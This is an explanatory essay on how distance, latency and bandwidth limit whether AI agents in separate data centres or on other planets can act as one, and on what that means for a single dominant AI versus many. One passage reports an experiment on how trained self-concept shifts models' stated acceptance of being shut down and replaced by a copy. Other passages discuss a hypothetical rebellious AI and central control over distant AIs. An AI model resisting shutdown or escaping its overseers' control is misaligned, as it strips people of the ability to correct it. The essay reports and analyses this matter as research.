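# How distance, delay and bandwidth limit coordination among AI agents in different places

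## What would it mean for AIs in different places to act as one?

Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips. A message from one data centre to another takes time to arrive, and the link between them can carry only a limited amount of data per second. Within a building, the delay matters mainly to engineers. It grows to a fraction of a second between continents, minutes or hours between planets, and years between stars.

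These limits bear on a dispute about whether the future holds one dominant AI or many independent ones. If AIs in different places cannot act as one, then perhaps no single AI can ever run everything, and any civilisation that spreads far enough will contain many independent AIs by default. Whether that follows depends heavily on what "act as one" means, and writers mean several different things by it.

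### What an AI agent is, and why it can be in many places

Most AI systems that converse or write software are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates what comes next. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the end of the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. A 500-token reply takes 500 of these rounds. In the basic method, each round must finish before the next can start, which becomes a problem when part of the calculation happens on another continent.

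A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights as the model makes mistakes. Using the finished model is called inference, and it normally doesn't change the weights. A model by itself only produces output. An AI agent is a model connected by ordinary code to tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer, so that the system can make plans and pursue a goal with little human help.

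A model's weights are a file, so a company can load them onto machines in Ireland, Oregon and Singapore and run thousands of copies at once. Commercial services already do this. They spread incoming requests among banks of identical servers, so two questions in the same conversation may go to different machines. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation may involve several data centres on several continents.

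The user notices none of this, because whichever machine answers has the conversation so far to work from. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to that thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, an essay on his argument, explains it with an Amazon shopping cart, which is still one cart even though machines around the world implement it. So being spread over several places does not by itself turn one thing into many. But the cart only works because each machine can get an up-to-date record of its contents, which requires communication.

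### Latency, bandwidth and decision time

Latency is the time a message takes to travel from sender to receiver. A round trip is the time for a message to go out and an answer to come back. Bandwidth is the number of bits a link can carry per second. Latency and bandwidth are different, though people often call both "speed". A lorry full of hard disks, for example, has very high bandwidth but also very high latency. Adding cables increases bandwidth, but it cannot reduce latency below the time light takes to cover the distance.

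Whether a delay matters depends on what the agent is doing. Decision time is how long an agent takes to choose one action of a given kind, and the delay ratio is the round-trip time divided by the decision time. Suppose a company runs a worldwide supply network of factories, ships and warehouses from data centres in Frankfurt and Singapore, with AI agents at both. Take the round trip between them as a fifth of a second. If an agent spends twenty minutes working out next month's shipping schedule, the delay ratio is about 1 in 6,000, and the agents can consult each other as often as they like. If the decision is the choice of a single token, and the model produces fifty tokens a second, the delay ratio over the same cable is 10.

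### Five kinds of unity

Biologists have a similar counting problem. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI, describes an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. Whether it counts as one organism or 47,000 depends on why you are asking. The two data centres could have at least five things in common, and each would send different traffic over the cable.

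| What the sites share | What crosses the ocean | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Half-finished results of one calculation | At every token |
| Weights | The model file and any changes to it | At each update |
| Memory | News of orders, stock and promises | At every relevant event |
| A plan | Instructions and revisions | When the plan changes |
| A goal | A statement of what to achieve | Once, at the start |

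With shared computation, machines in Frankfurt hold the first half of the model and machines in Singapore hold the second. Neither half can produce a word alone, so if the cable breaks, the system stops, even mid-sentence. For each token, Frankfurt sends its partial result to Singapore, which finishes the computation and sends back the chosen token before the next round begins. Each round trip takes a fifth of a second, so writing a 500-token email to a port authority includes 100 seconds of transit time.

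Sharing weights takes far less communication, as long as the weights stay fixed. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A link of ten gigabits per second moves that in about 27 minutes, and then the sites need no contact until the next version. If each site keeps learning from its own orders, the two sets of weights start to differ on the first day, and keeping them the same takes continuous traffic. With shared weights, the AIs at both sites have the same knowledge and habits, but neither can tell from the weights what the other has just done. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on AI identity, makes the same point, that an AI that identifies with its model as a whole gives up being aware of all its own actions at once.

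Identical weights don't guarantee identical aims either. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent's goals as coming partly from training and partly from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the surroundings. The company's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent could run on the same weights and still bargain against each other.

Models also don't automatically take a copy to be themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that spelled out one meaning of "I". Versions that learned "I am my weights" said yes 70% of the time, and versions that learned "I am my objective"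 said yes 80% of the time. Versions that learned to identify with a single running process never said yes. When the scenario proposed shutting the model down and handing its work to the identical deployment, the "weights" versions approved in 74% of responses, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated system. These are answers to short written scenarios, and an agent running a real supply network might behave differently. Still, a modest amount of training changed the answers substantially, even though the copy was as identical as before.

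Shared memory prevents the most ordinary failures. Suppose a Rotterdam warehouse holds 500 pumps. An agent in Frankfurt promises all of them to one customer, and a tenth of a second later an agent in Singapore, which hasn't yet received the news, promises all of them to another. Both agents acted correctly on the records they had. To rule this out, either each site has to check with the other before promising anything, which adds a round trip of delay every time, or only one site can have the authority to promise the pumps.

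Giving the pumps to one site is already a shared plan. Under such a plan, Frankfurt sells from the European warehouses, Singapore sells from the Asian ones, and a named site reorders if stock falls below a set level. The sites can run like this for days without communicating, so a broken cable does no harm at first. But if something happens that the plan doesn't cover, such as a canal closing, the sites must communicate or guess.

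Last, the sites may share only a goal, such as minimizing late deliveries within a budget. They need no messages after the start, but both may see the shortage and order replacement pumps, leaving the company with twice as many as it needs. *The Pando Problem* suggests that similar AIs might do better than this, because a system can treat its own likely choice as evidence of what its twin will choose. The essay argues this from decision theory and analogy, not from experiment. The approach fails if Singapore knows about the canal and Frankfurt does not. It can fail even when both know everything, because two identical agents with identical information may both place an order that only one of them should place. A difference fixed in advance, such as "Frankfurt goes first", solves that.

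To share a goal, agents must also be aiming for the same outcome. Arbel and colleagues discuss "indexical" goals, which an agent counts as achieved only if that very agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't achieve that goal when a friend climbs it. If the company tells both data centres to "maximise the sales of your own site", they are competitors even though their instructions are identical.

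Agents can be united in one of the five ways without being united in all the looser ones. Agents from rival developers can follow one plan even though their weights differ, and copies of one model can work for opposite sides. To decide whom to hold responsible, Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. If both are happy whenever either gets her way, each will gladly take the blame for the other, and the law does better to treat them as one, despite their separate bodies and minds.

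### One power or many

The dispute about the future of AI is more about power than minds, and its main term, "singleton", comes from political theory as much as from computing. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

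A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic full of people with conflicting aims, since in Bostrom's words a singleton "need not be monolithic". He adds that it could exist without any government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and cultures would together count as the agency that a singleton requires. In the terms used above, a world republic needs something like a shared plan, and the converged cultures need only a shared goal. Neither needs shared computation, so settling the dispute over how large a single mind could grow before delay divided it into separate minds would not tell us how large a singleton could grow.

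Other writers use different definitions, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from this. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligence shapes the future, with a multipolar one, in which several do so through cooperation or conflict. A thousand AIs under one binding charter would be multipolar by that definition and could well be a singleton by Bostrom's. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, describes a singleton as a single superintelligent agent in control of everything, but it also assumes that agents with the same utility function (roughly, the same ranking of all possible outcomes) coordinate well enough to count as one agent. The pumps in Rotterdam show what that assumption leaves out. In the comments on the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt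 asked about "cooperative singletons", worlds that act in a unified way because actors with originally different goals cooperate closely enough. The essay's author conceded that the line between these and cooperative multipolar worlds is "a bit blurry".

The distinction is less blurry if it is based on independence. A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several independent AIs, or states and companies backed by AI, hold comparable power. AIs that answer to a common authority they cannot throw off don't qualify, however many there are. An ecosystem outcome is a multipolar outcome with a very large number of interacting AIs, where markets and selection shape events more than bargaining among a few big players does. *How to Count AIs* partly illustrates this with a legal proposal for companies that humans own and AIs run. Badly governed companies would squander their money and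 computing power and fail, leaving those that hold together around coherent goals, without anyone having to negotiate that result.

Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and other problems that independent powers cannot solve, but warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one. They argue that if each new superintelligence has a one in ten chance of sharing human values, a single winner has only that chance of being on humanity's side, whereas about a tenth of a large population will be. They accept that this advantage could disappear if the superintelligences fight each other persistently.

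Bostrom's definition of a singleton depends partly on distance. He writes that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another, but that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. The difficult cases are in between, where messages and ships arrive, but late. There, delay might undermine unity by hindering policing rather than thought. On Bostrom's account, a shared moral code could unify a civilisation only if monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough. Enforcement is harder when the enforcer learns of a violation years later.

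We therefore need to find out which kinds of unity a given distance rules out, and whether losing them produces independent powers. If the cable between Frankfurt and Singapore were cut for a month, shared computation would end within one token, shared memory would go stale within seconds, and the shared plan would last until the first unexpected event. By the end of the month, the two sites would have conflicting records and probably far more pumps than they needed. They would not be rivals as long as both were trying to keep the same network running, but they would become rivals if their goals had drifted apart during the month, or had never really been the same, and if each controlled enough to resist the other.

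## How long do messages take, and how large could one mind be?

A round trip between Frankfurt and Singapore in the supply network took 200 milliseconds, mostly because of the time light spends travelling through optical fibre. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a paper on the limits and consequences of fast computing, puts its speed in optical fibre at about 70% of that. This is roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, or 5 milliseconds for every 1,000 kilometres. Frankfurt and Singapore are about 10,000 kilometres apart, so a message needs at least 50 milliseconds each way. The round trip takes 200 milliseconds rather than 100 because cables don't run straight and machines along the route take time to read and forward each message.

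The table gives the shortest delay over a range of distances, assuming fibre on Earth and a radio or laser beam in space. The capacities are rough figures for links already built.

| Path | Distance | One-way delay | Capacity per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a data centre | 200 m | 1 microsecond | Hundreds of gigabits (one network port) |
| Across a city | 50 km | 0.25 milliseconds | Tens of terabits (one pair of fibres) |
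| Across a continent | 4,000 km | 20 milliseconds | Tens of terabits (one pair of fibres) |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 100 milliseconds | Hundreds of terabits (a new undersea cable) |
| Earth to Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | Hundreds of megabits (laser) |
| Earth to Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | Megabits (radio) |
| Earth to Jupiter | 590 to 970 million km | 33 to 54 minutes | Hundreds of kilobits (radio) |
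| Earth to Neptune | 4.3 to 4.7 billion km | About 4 hours | Tens of kilobits (radio) |

On Earth, a cable's capacity hardly falls with distance, because optical fibre confines the light and amplifiers along the way restore it. In space the beam spreads out, so a receiver farther away collects less power. Mars at its farthest is about a thousand times as far away as the Moon, so a dish there would receive about a millionth of the power that the same dish would receive on the Moon from the same transmitter.

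### Why money buys bandwidth but not latency

An operator who needs more bandwidth can lay a second fibre, send more colours of light down the first one, or raise the power. These don't all pay equally well. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of what physics allows very large computers to do, gives the standard formula for a noisy channel:

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

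Here C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the range of frequencies the channel uses in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. If the signal is a thousand times as strong as the noise, each hertz carries about 10 bits per second. Doubling the signal power raises that only to about 11, whereas each extra fibre adds as much capacity as the first. Adding fibres costs money, but physical limits won't prevent it for a long time. In the 2018 paper, Sandberg cites a rule of thumb that users' internet bandwidth grows by 50% a year, and estimates that this could continue for decades before reaching physical limits, perhaps late this century.

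Latency has no comparable room for improvement. Light in fibre already travels at 70% of its speed in a vacuum, so replacing all the world's fibre with a vacuum would cut the delay by less than a third. Companies can also reduce latency by paying for straighter routes or faster switching equipment. Between Frankfurt and Singapore, a straight path through a vacuum would cut the round trip from 200 milliseconds to about 70. No amount of spending could reduce it further, because signals can't travel faster than light.

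Adding capacity to a long link mostly puts more data in transit. A fiber path carrying ten terabits per second with a one-way delay of 100 milliseconds holds one terabit at any moment. Doubling the capacity raises that to two terabits, but the first bit still takes 100 milliseconds to arrive.

More bandwidth can still reduce the number of queries that agents have to send to another site. If Singapore sends Frankfurt every change to its stock records, an agent in Frankfurt can look up the number of pumps locally in microseconds. With more bandwidth, the sites can share more of their records this way. But because of latency, Frankfurt's copy is a tenth of a second old, so agents could still promise the same pump twice.

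### Delay ratios for people and for language models

The delay ratio is the round trip divided by the decision time. If an agent waits for an answer from the far site before every decision, each one takes the decision time plus a round trip, so its work slows down by a factor of one plus the delay ratio. At a ratio of 0.01 the slowdown is 1%, too small to notice, while at a ratio of 100 the agent spends 99% of its time waiting.

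People need about 200 milliseconds for a quick reaction. Many commercial language models write around 100 tokens a second for a single user, and the fastest specialised chips reach about 2,000. If each round of calculation yields one token, choosing a token takes 10 milliseconds at the slower speed and half a millisecond at the faster one.

| Path | Round trip | Person (0.2 s) | One token at 100 a second | One token at 2,000 a second | 500-token reply at 2,000 a second |
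|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a data centre | 2 microseconds | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.000008 |
| Across a city | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Across a continent | 40 milliseconds | 0.2 | 4 | 80 | 0.16 |
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 1 | 20 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Earth to Moon | 2.6 seconds | 13 | 260 | 5,200 | 10 |
| Earth to Mars (typical) | 25 minutes | 7,500 | 150,000 | 3 million | 6,000 |

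Two people on opposite sides of the Earth can just about hold a normal conversation, with a ratio of 1. Two copies of a fast model can exchange 500-token messages over the same distance at about the same ratio. But if a model had to wait for a reply from the other side of the world before every token, its speed would drop from 100 tokens a second to 4.8, or from 2,000 to 5, so a chip twenty times as fast would make it almost no faster.

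Sandberg's 1999 paper uses a similar ratio with a much shorter divisor. It divides the one-way travel time across a system by one "clock cycle" of the system's parts. For a human brain, he assumes a length of 10 centimetres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a neural cycle of a millisecond, which gives a ratio of 1. For a microprocessor of the time, the ratio was between 0.001 and 0.01. For the internet he gets about 3, but only because he sets its size at 1,000 kilometres. Using 20,000 kilometres, the distance to the other side of the world, gives 67 at the full speed of light and 100 in fibre.

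Much of the dispute about how large one mind could be comes from which of these times people use in the calculation. A message needs a fifth of a second to go halfway round the Earth and back. A 3-gigahertz processor ticks 600 million times in that period, so measured in ticks, the planet looks far too large for one mind. The same delay hardly matters for the agent with twenty minutes to plan its shipping.

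### The largest mind for a given decision time

Suppose a mind fills a sphere of radius r, its signals travel at the speed of light c, and it must settle a decision within a time T. A signal from one edge to the opposite edge covers a distance of 2r and takes 2r/c. For one such signal to arrive in time, 2r/c can be no more than T, so

r = cT/2

is the largest radius that works. The formula is the same if the centre has to send a question to the edge and get an answer back, because that signal also covers 2r. At this size the delay ratio between centre and edge is exactly 1. If one edge has to question the opposite edge and wait for the answer, the distance doubles and the largest radius is cT/4. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post on planet-sized computers, gives both limits. It also works out that two points chosen at random are on average only slightly more than one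 radius apart, so a typical message takes about half as long as the slowest one.

| Decision time T | What might take that long | Largest radius, cT/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nanoseconds | A tenth of a second of human thought, a billion times faster | 1.5 cm |
| 100 nanoseconds | The same thought, a million times faster | 15 m |
| 0.5 milliseconds | One token at 2,000 a second | 75 km |
| 10 milliseconds | One token at 100 a second | 1,500 km |
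| 0.1 seconds | A quick human perception or response | 15,000 km |
| 17 minutes | A short piece of planning | 150 million km |
| 2.8 hours | A long meeting | 1.5 billion km |
| 1 day | A considered decision | 13 billion km |

The radii are about a third smaller in fibre. The row for a tenth of a second matches a figure in Sandberg's 1999 paper. He reasons that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a software mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays forced it to slow down.

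### The case for a mind the size of a building

One argument holds that advanced minds will be tiny and very numerous. It starts from the fact that a neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip switches billions of times a second. If a brain takes about a thousand of its own ticks to produce one second of thought, an electronic version that needed a thousand ticks at a billion a second would think a million times faster than a person. It would do a year's worth of thinking in about 32 seconds.

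To such a mind, light would seem to move at 300 metres a second, and a round trip halfway round the Earth would take 2.3 subjective days. Based on the figures in the table, it could operate as one mind in real time only within about 15 metres, so it could converse normally only with others in the same building.

If chips reach 100 gigahertz and a better design needs only a hundred ticks for each second of thought, the mind runs a billion times faster than a person, and light seems to cover 30 centimetres a second. The mind's largest radius falls to 1.5 centimetres for a decision that would take a person a tenth of a second. If each decision can take the equivalent of a full human second, the radius rises to 15 centimetres, about the size of a desktop computer. The round trip halfway round the Earth takes more than six subjective years. Bandwidth per subjective second shrinks by the same factor.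 Cables carrying 8 terabits per second, roughly the whole transatlantic capacity in 2011, would need 100 seconds to move a mind of 10¹⁴ bytes across the Atlantic, and the minds waiting for it would experience that as about 3,200 years.

When news took months to cross a continent, new words and customs arose locally faster than they could spread, so dialects became languages and peoples grew apart. The argument is that minds running at a billion times human speed would be at least as isolated from each other, even on one planet. By this reasoning, their civilisation would break up into countless separate cultures, and a singleton, a world government or even a global market would be unlikely or impossible.

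The arithmetic for the size of a mind is sound once the extra factor of ten is removed, but the conclusion about singletons is much weaker. To minds running a million times faster than people, a message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take less time than a letter from Rome to Egypt once took. The sailing empires held together with delays of months, sometimes close to a year. Minds would have to run about 160 million times faster than people for that same round trip to feel like a year. Beyond that speed, the history of empires offers no examples of rule with such long delays, but this does not show that such rule is impossible.

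The comparison with languages is also loose. Dialects drift partly because each generation learns imperfectly from the last. An AI with fixed weights does not go through this process, though one that keeps learning in isolation may well drift.

### Can a fast mind simply wait?

A mind doesn't have to run at top speed all the time. If a reply will take two subjective days, a program can pause until it arrives and experience no wait. Boredom and impatience are features of human psychology, and an AI whose goals require contact with a distant site has a good reason to tolerate the delay. It therefore seems that fast minds need not lose interest in anything far away.

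But waiting is a disadvantage when a nearby competitor doesn't wait. Trading firms pay to put their computers next to a stock exchange's machines because prices can change before a message from another city arrives. An agent that consulted a distant partner before each trade would lose to one that didn't. So a fast mind can be large when making decisions where nobody can exploit the delay, but it has to make other decisions locally.

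Many contests also involve moving matter, which is slower than thought. Sandberg points out in the 2018 paper that the physical world responds slowly from the perspective of a fast controller. A command has to travel to a machine, the machine has to move, and the result has to travel back. Large machines usually respond more slowly than small ones. If a rebellious AI needed a week to build a factory, a central authority could exchange about three million messages with the far side of the Earth in the meantime, however many subjective centuries passed for both of them. But an attack on software might be over before a warning arrived. Delay therefore threatens unity on Earth mainly where power depends on software alone.

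Another reply is that latency and bandwidth limit a mind in different ways. Latency matters most when a mind works in a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A mind that can divide its work into parts that run side by side can tolerate long delays, provided that it can move enough data between the parts. Some theories hold that consciousness is essentially serial. If they are right, a mind might be able to spread from Earth to the moons of Jupiter, while a single stream of consciousness could not. Defenders of the small-mind view answer that speeding up thought makes both problems worse, since a gigabit per second becomes a kilobit per subjective second at a million times human speed. That is true, but only the lost bandwidth can be made up, by adding more cable.

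Today's AI systems are nowhere near these speeds. A person speaks at roughly 3 tokens a second, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 30 times as fast, and one that writes 2,000 is about 600 times as fast. For these models, a round trip halfway round the Earth would be equivalent to a person waiting six seconds and two minutes, respectively. Words are a crude measure of thought, but both speeds are far short of a millionfold. The gap exists because a model takes an enormous number of clock ticks to produce each word. At 100 tokens a second, a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz goes through 15 million ticks per token, so a second's worth of speech takes about 50 million. The argument for millionfold speed was based on a thousand. Better hardware could close some of this gap. Sandberg estimates that switches could become about a hundred thousand times faster before they reached the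 hard limits for ordinary matter. But faster switches aren't enough by themselves to make a model think fast, because most of the time currently goes into moving weights around and doing a very large amount of arithmetic for each token.

### The case for a mind the size of the solar system

In the opposite estimate, a mind that takes minutes to hours to coordinate could have a radius of 1 to 10 astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, which light covers in 8.3 minutes. From r = cT/2, a radius of 1 AU needs a decision time of about 17 minutes, and a radius of 10 AU, slightly beyond Saturn's orbit, needs 2.8 hours, so the range is correct. A radius that includes Neptune, 30 AU from the Sun, needs a little more than 8 hours.

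The two estimates use nearly the same formula. Their radii, 15 metres and one astronomical unit, differ by a factor of ten billion because their decision times, 100 nanoseconds and 17 minutes, differ by the same factor. Neither radius is therefore a finding about minds in general. The formula has no upper limit. With a decision time of a century, it allows a mind with a radius of 50 light years, but that figure means little until someone identifies a decision that can wait a century and needs every part of the mind.

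The estimates also assume different kinds of unity. In the small-mind argument, all parts of a mind make each decision together from the same up-to-date knowledge, which requires shared memory and probably shared computation. In the solar-system mind, local parts think quickly on their own, and at longer intervals they exchange results and settle the few matters that concern them all. They share goals, plans and a memory that is always somewhat out of date, but they are too far apart to compute each word together. If a language model with a radius of 10 astronomical units had to send a signal from its centre to its edge and back for every token, a 500-token email would take 58 days.

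Even under this estimate, a part that is light-hours from the centre has to handle sudden events by itself, and its autonomy grows with distance. Whether it is a separate agent depends on its goals and on how well the centre can correct it, which can't be inferred from the radius.

Sandberg described such a layered arrangement in 1999, modelled on the human brain. Reflexes and much of perception run on fast local circuits, and slower systems regulate them when necessary, yet a person still feels like a single agent acting in real time. Sandberg conjectures that minds with many more layers could be far larger without losing their unity at the highest level, since most of the work would happen in the fast lower layers. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* extends the idea to whole civilisations to argue against the claim that fast beings would ignore the outside world. The individual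 members might find the universe frozen, while the civilisation as a whole, acting through slower layers, found it moving at a convenient speed. This is plausible, but neither work tests it or explains how the top layer would keep control over lower layers that think millions of times faster.

### Heat and weight also make large minds slow

Heat also limits how large a computer can be. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a bigger ball of the same material gets hotter. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates the largest sphere that can radiate its heat away without melting, taking 3,600 kelvin as the temperature at which all ordinary matter melts. At about 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly the power density of a processor, the largest radius is 29 centimetres. Light crosses that sphere in 2 nanoseconds, so heat would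 stop its growth long before delay interfered with choosing a token. At the much lower power density of a human brain, the limit is 2 kilometres.

Pumping coolant through the interior allows larger machines, though the pipes take up room and push the computing parts farther apart. Running the machine more slowly allows a greater increase in size. The same post considers a design built from quantum dots, tiny structures that can act as switches. At full speed, it could have a radius of 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, it would give off a thousandth of the heat and could have a radius of 470 kilometres. Heat, like light delay, therefore limits how fast a large solid computer can run.

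Gravity also limits the size of a solid mind. In the 1999 paper, Sandberg calculates that a solid diamond ball would start to crush itself at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Light crosses a ball of that size in 65 milliseconds, so a solid mind running at human speed would reach the limit set by gravity before the limit set by delay. Sandberg discusses ways to hold up heavier structures, such as streams of magnetic pellets, but a mind larger than a planet would more likely be a swarm of separate computers, which has plenty of surface for cooling and doesn't crush itself. The computers in a swarm would be linked by long-distance messages, as AI agents in different data centres already are.

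Wiring also makes a large mind harder to build. Sandberg notes that if every processor in a solid sphere had its own link to every other, the number of links would grow with the sixth power of the radius. Doubling the radius would give eight times as many processors and about 64 times as many links. Any large mind therefore has to leave most pairs of its parts without a direct connection.

### What large brains do about delay

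Biological brains have long had to cope with delay over distances of a few centimetres, because signals in nerve fibres move millions of times more slowly than light. *Time is of the essence* (1994), a paper by the neuroscientist Ringo and colleagues, estimates that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel between the two temporal lobes of a human brain along a fibre of average thickness. They argued that one crossing might be tolerable, but that a process needing many passes back and forth would be far too slow. Ten crossings at 25 milliseconds take a quarter of a second, longer than a quick reaction. They concluded that a large brain should gather the circuits for each fast, detailed task on one side, and that this could explain why the two halves of the human brain specialise. They predicted strong specialisation in elephants and whales too.

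Unlike a network engineer working with light, a brain can reduce latency by using thicker fibres, which carry signals faster but take up more space. *Beyond scaling*, a paper on how brains reorganise as they become more capable, gives delays between the halves of the human brain that range from a few milliseconds for thick motor fibres to more than 15 for thin ones at the front. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque's, reviews earlier work which found that most fibres between the two halves are about as thick in large brains as in small ones. Large brains add only a small number of very thick ones. Thickening every fibre would make the brain bigger, which would lengthen the fibres and bring back some of the delay.

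The evidence that delay causes specialisation is mixed. Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues, in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, found that larger human brains have relatively more connections within each half and relatively fewer between the halves, as Ringo's idea predicts. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested the idea across 28 species, using paw or hand preference as a sign of specialisation. If delay were the main cause, species with larger brains should have fewer animals without a preferred side, but brain mass had no significant effect on that number. Larger-brained species had more right-sided animals, but they also had fewer left-sided ones, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. The results supported only two of the six registered predictions. The researchers suggest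 an explanation unrelated to delay, that social animals may benefit from favouring the same side as each other.

Paw preference is an indirect sign of how a brain divides its work, and the sample contained many primates and no whales or elephants. The wiring result is more direct evidence about the effect of distance, and it fits what we would expect from the delay ratio, but it comes from one species and doesn't prove that delay is the cause. A system with slow internal links can remain one agent if it keeps rapid back-and-forth work in one place and sends only the results over the slow links.

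## Can one model be run or trained across distant sites?

Splitting a language model between two cities badly slows its replies, because its parts must exchange data constantly as it writes. Training involves longer stretches of calculation between exchanges, and since 2023 researchers have found ways for distant sites to compare results hundreds of times less often, with a small loss in quality.

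### Running a model across two sites

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers representing a token, multiplies it by some of the model's weights, and passes a new list, called the activations, to the next layer. A large model may have 100 layers. If the weights don't fit on one machine, engineers can divide the model in two main ways.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across machines. Each machine uses its slice of the layer's weights to calculate part of the output. The machines then add their parts together, because the next calculation needs the total. In the standard design they do this twice per layer, once after the layer draws in information from earlier tokens and once after it processes the result further.

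Within a data centre, each exchange takes microseconds. Suppose instead that half the machines are in Virginia and half in Oregon, with 4,000 km of fibre between them. Each exchange then takes 20 milliseconds, even if both sites send their partial sums at the same moment. A hundred layers with two exchanges each add up to 4 seconds per token, so a 500-token reply takes 33 minutes. More bandwidth would hardly help, because the messages are small and nearly all of the 20 milliseconds is travel time. If the activations for one token are 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, a link of 10 gigabits per second sends them in 26 microseconds.

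Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model's stack of layers between sites. With layers 1 to 50 in Virginia and layers 51 to 100 in Oregon, each token needs a round trip of 40 milliseconds, which limits the model to 25 tokens a second however fast its chips are. If computing each token takes another 10 milliseconds, the rate falls to 20 tokens a second. A person reading the reply might not mind, but an agent that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts would need 42 minutes, compared with about 8 minutes on one site. Between Earth and Mars, where a round trip typically takes 25 minutes, a 500-token reply would take almost nine days.

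The limit applies to a single stream of text. While one conversation's activations cross the country, both sites can work on hundreds of other conversations, so the chips stay busy and total output hardly falls. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on pooled hardware, used a pipeline across scattered machines to generate training data for the SYNTHETIC-2 project. Delay matters little in such a project because nobody is waiting for a particular answer.

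Operators can also raise the limit by having a small model in Virginia draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the large model accepts an average of four drafted tokens per pass, the limit rises from 25 tokens a second to 100. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable.

A large company rarely has a reason to split a model across distant sites. A trillion weights at two bytes each fit on a few dozen chips, so every data centre can hold complete copies and answer requests by itself. Splitting a model appeals more to people who pool small machines, since no member needs enough memory for the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for such a group to train and run a model together without the complete weights ever existing in one place. The result is one system in many places, but it has to send data across the network for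 every token.

### Why training tolerates more distance

In training, the text already exists, so the model can process thousands of tokens at the same time, predicting each from the ones before it. One training step covers a batch of text that may contain millions of tokens. The machines measure the errors in the predictions and calculate a gradient, a list with one number for each weight, giving the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. A program called an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and then the next step begins.

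*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one training step takes 20 seconds for a model with 671 billion parameters (weights). With a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the delay ratio is 0.002, so latency hardly matters and bandwidth becomes the problem.

In data-parallel training, the usual way to split the work, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, so each computes different gradients. The sites average these gradients and all apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical. If they skipped a single exchange, the copies would start to differ, and the sites would compute later gradients on slightly different models. Ordinary data-parallel training therefore exchanges gradients at every step.

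The gradient of a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, the same size as the weights, and takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each step takes 20 seconds of computation and the chips wait for the exchange, they work only a ninth of the time. Exchanging once every 500 steps would reduce the average delay to about 0.3 seconds per step. An operator can therefore buy a much larger link or train with fewer exchanges.

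### Buying enough bandwidth

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calculates what the larger link would cost. It considers a training run that uses 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than any single American power plant can produce. It spreads the run over 23 sites near gas plants with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days, in 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Larger batches would allow longer steps, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch improves the gradient very little.

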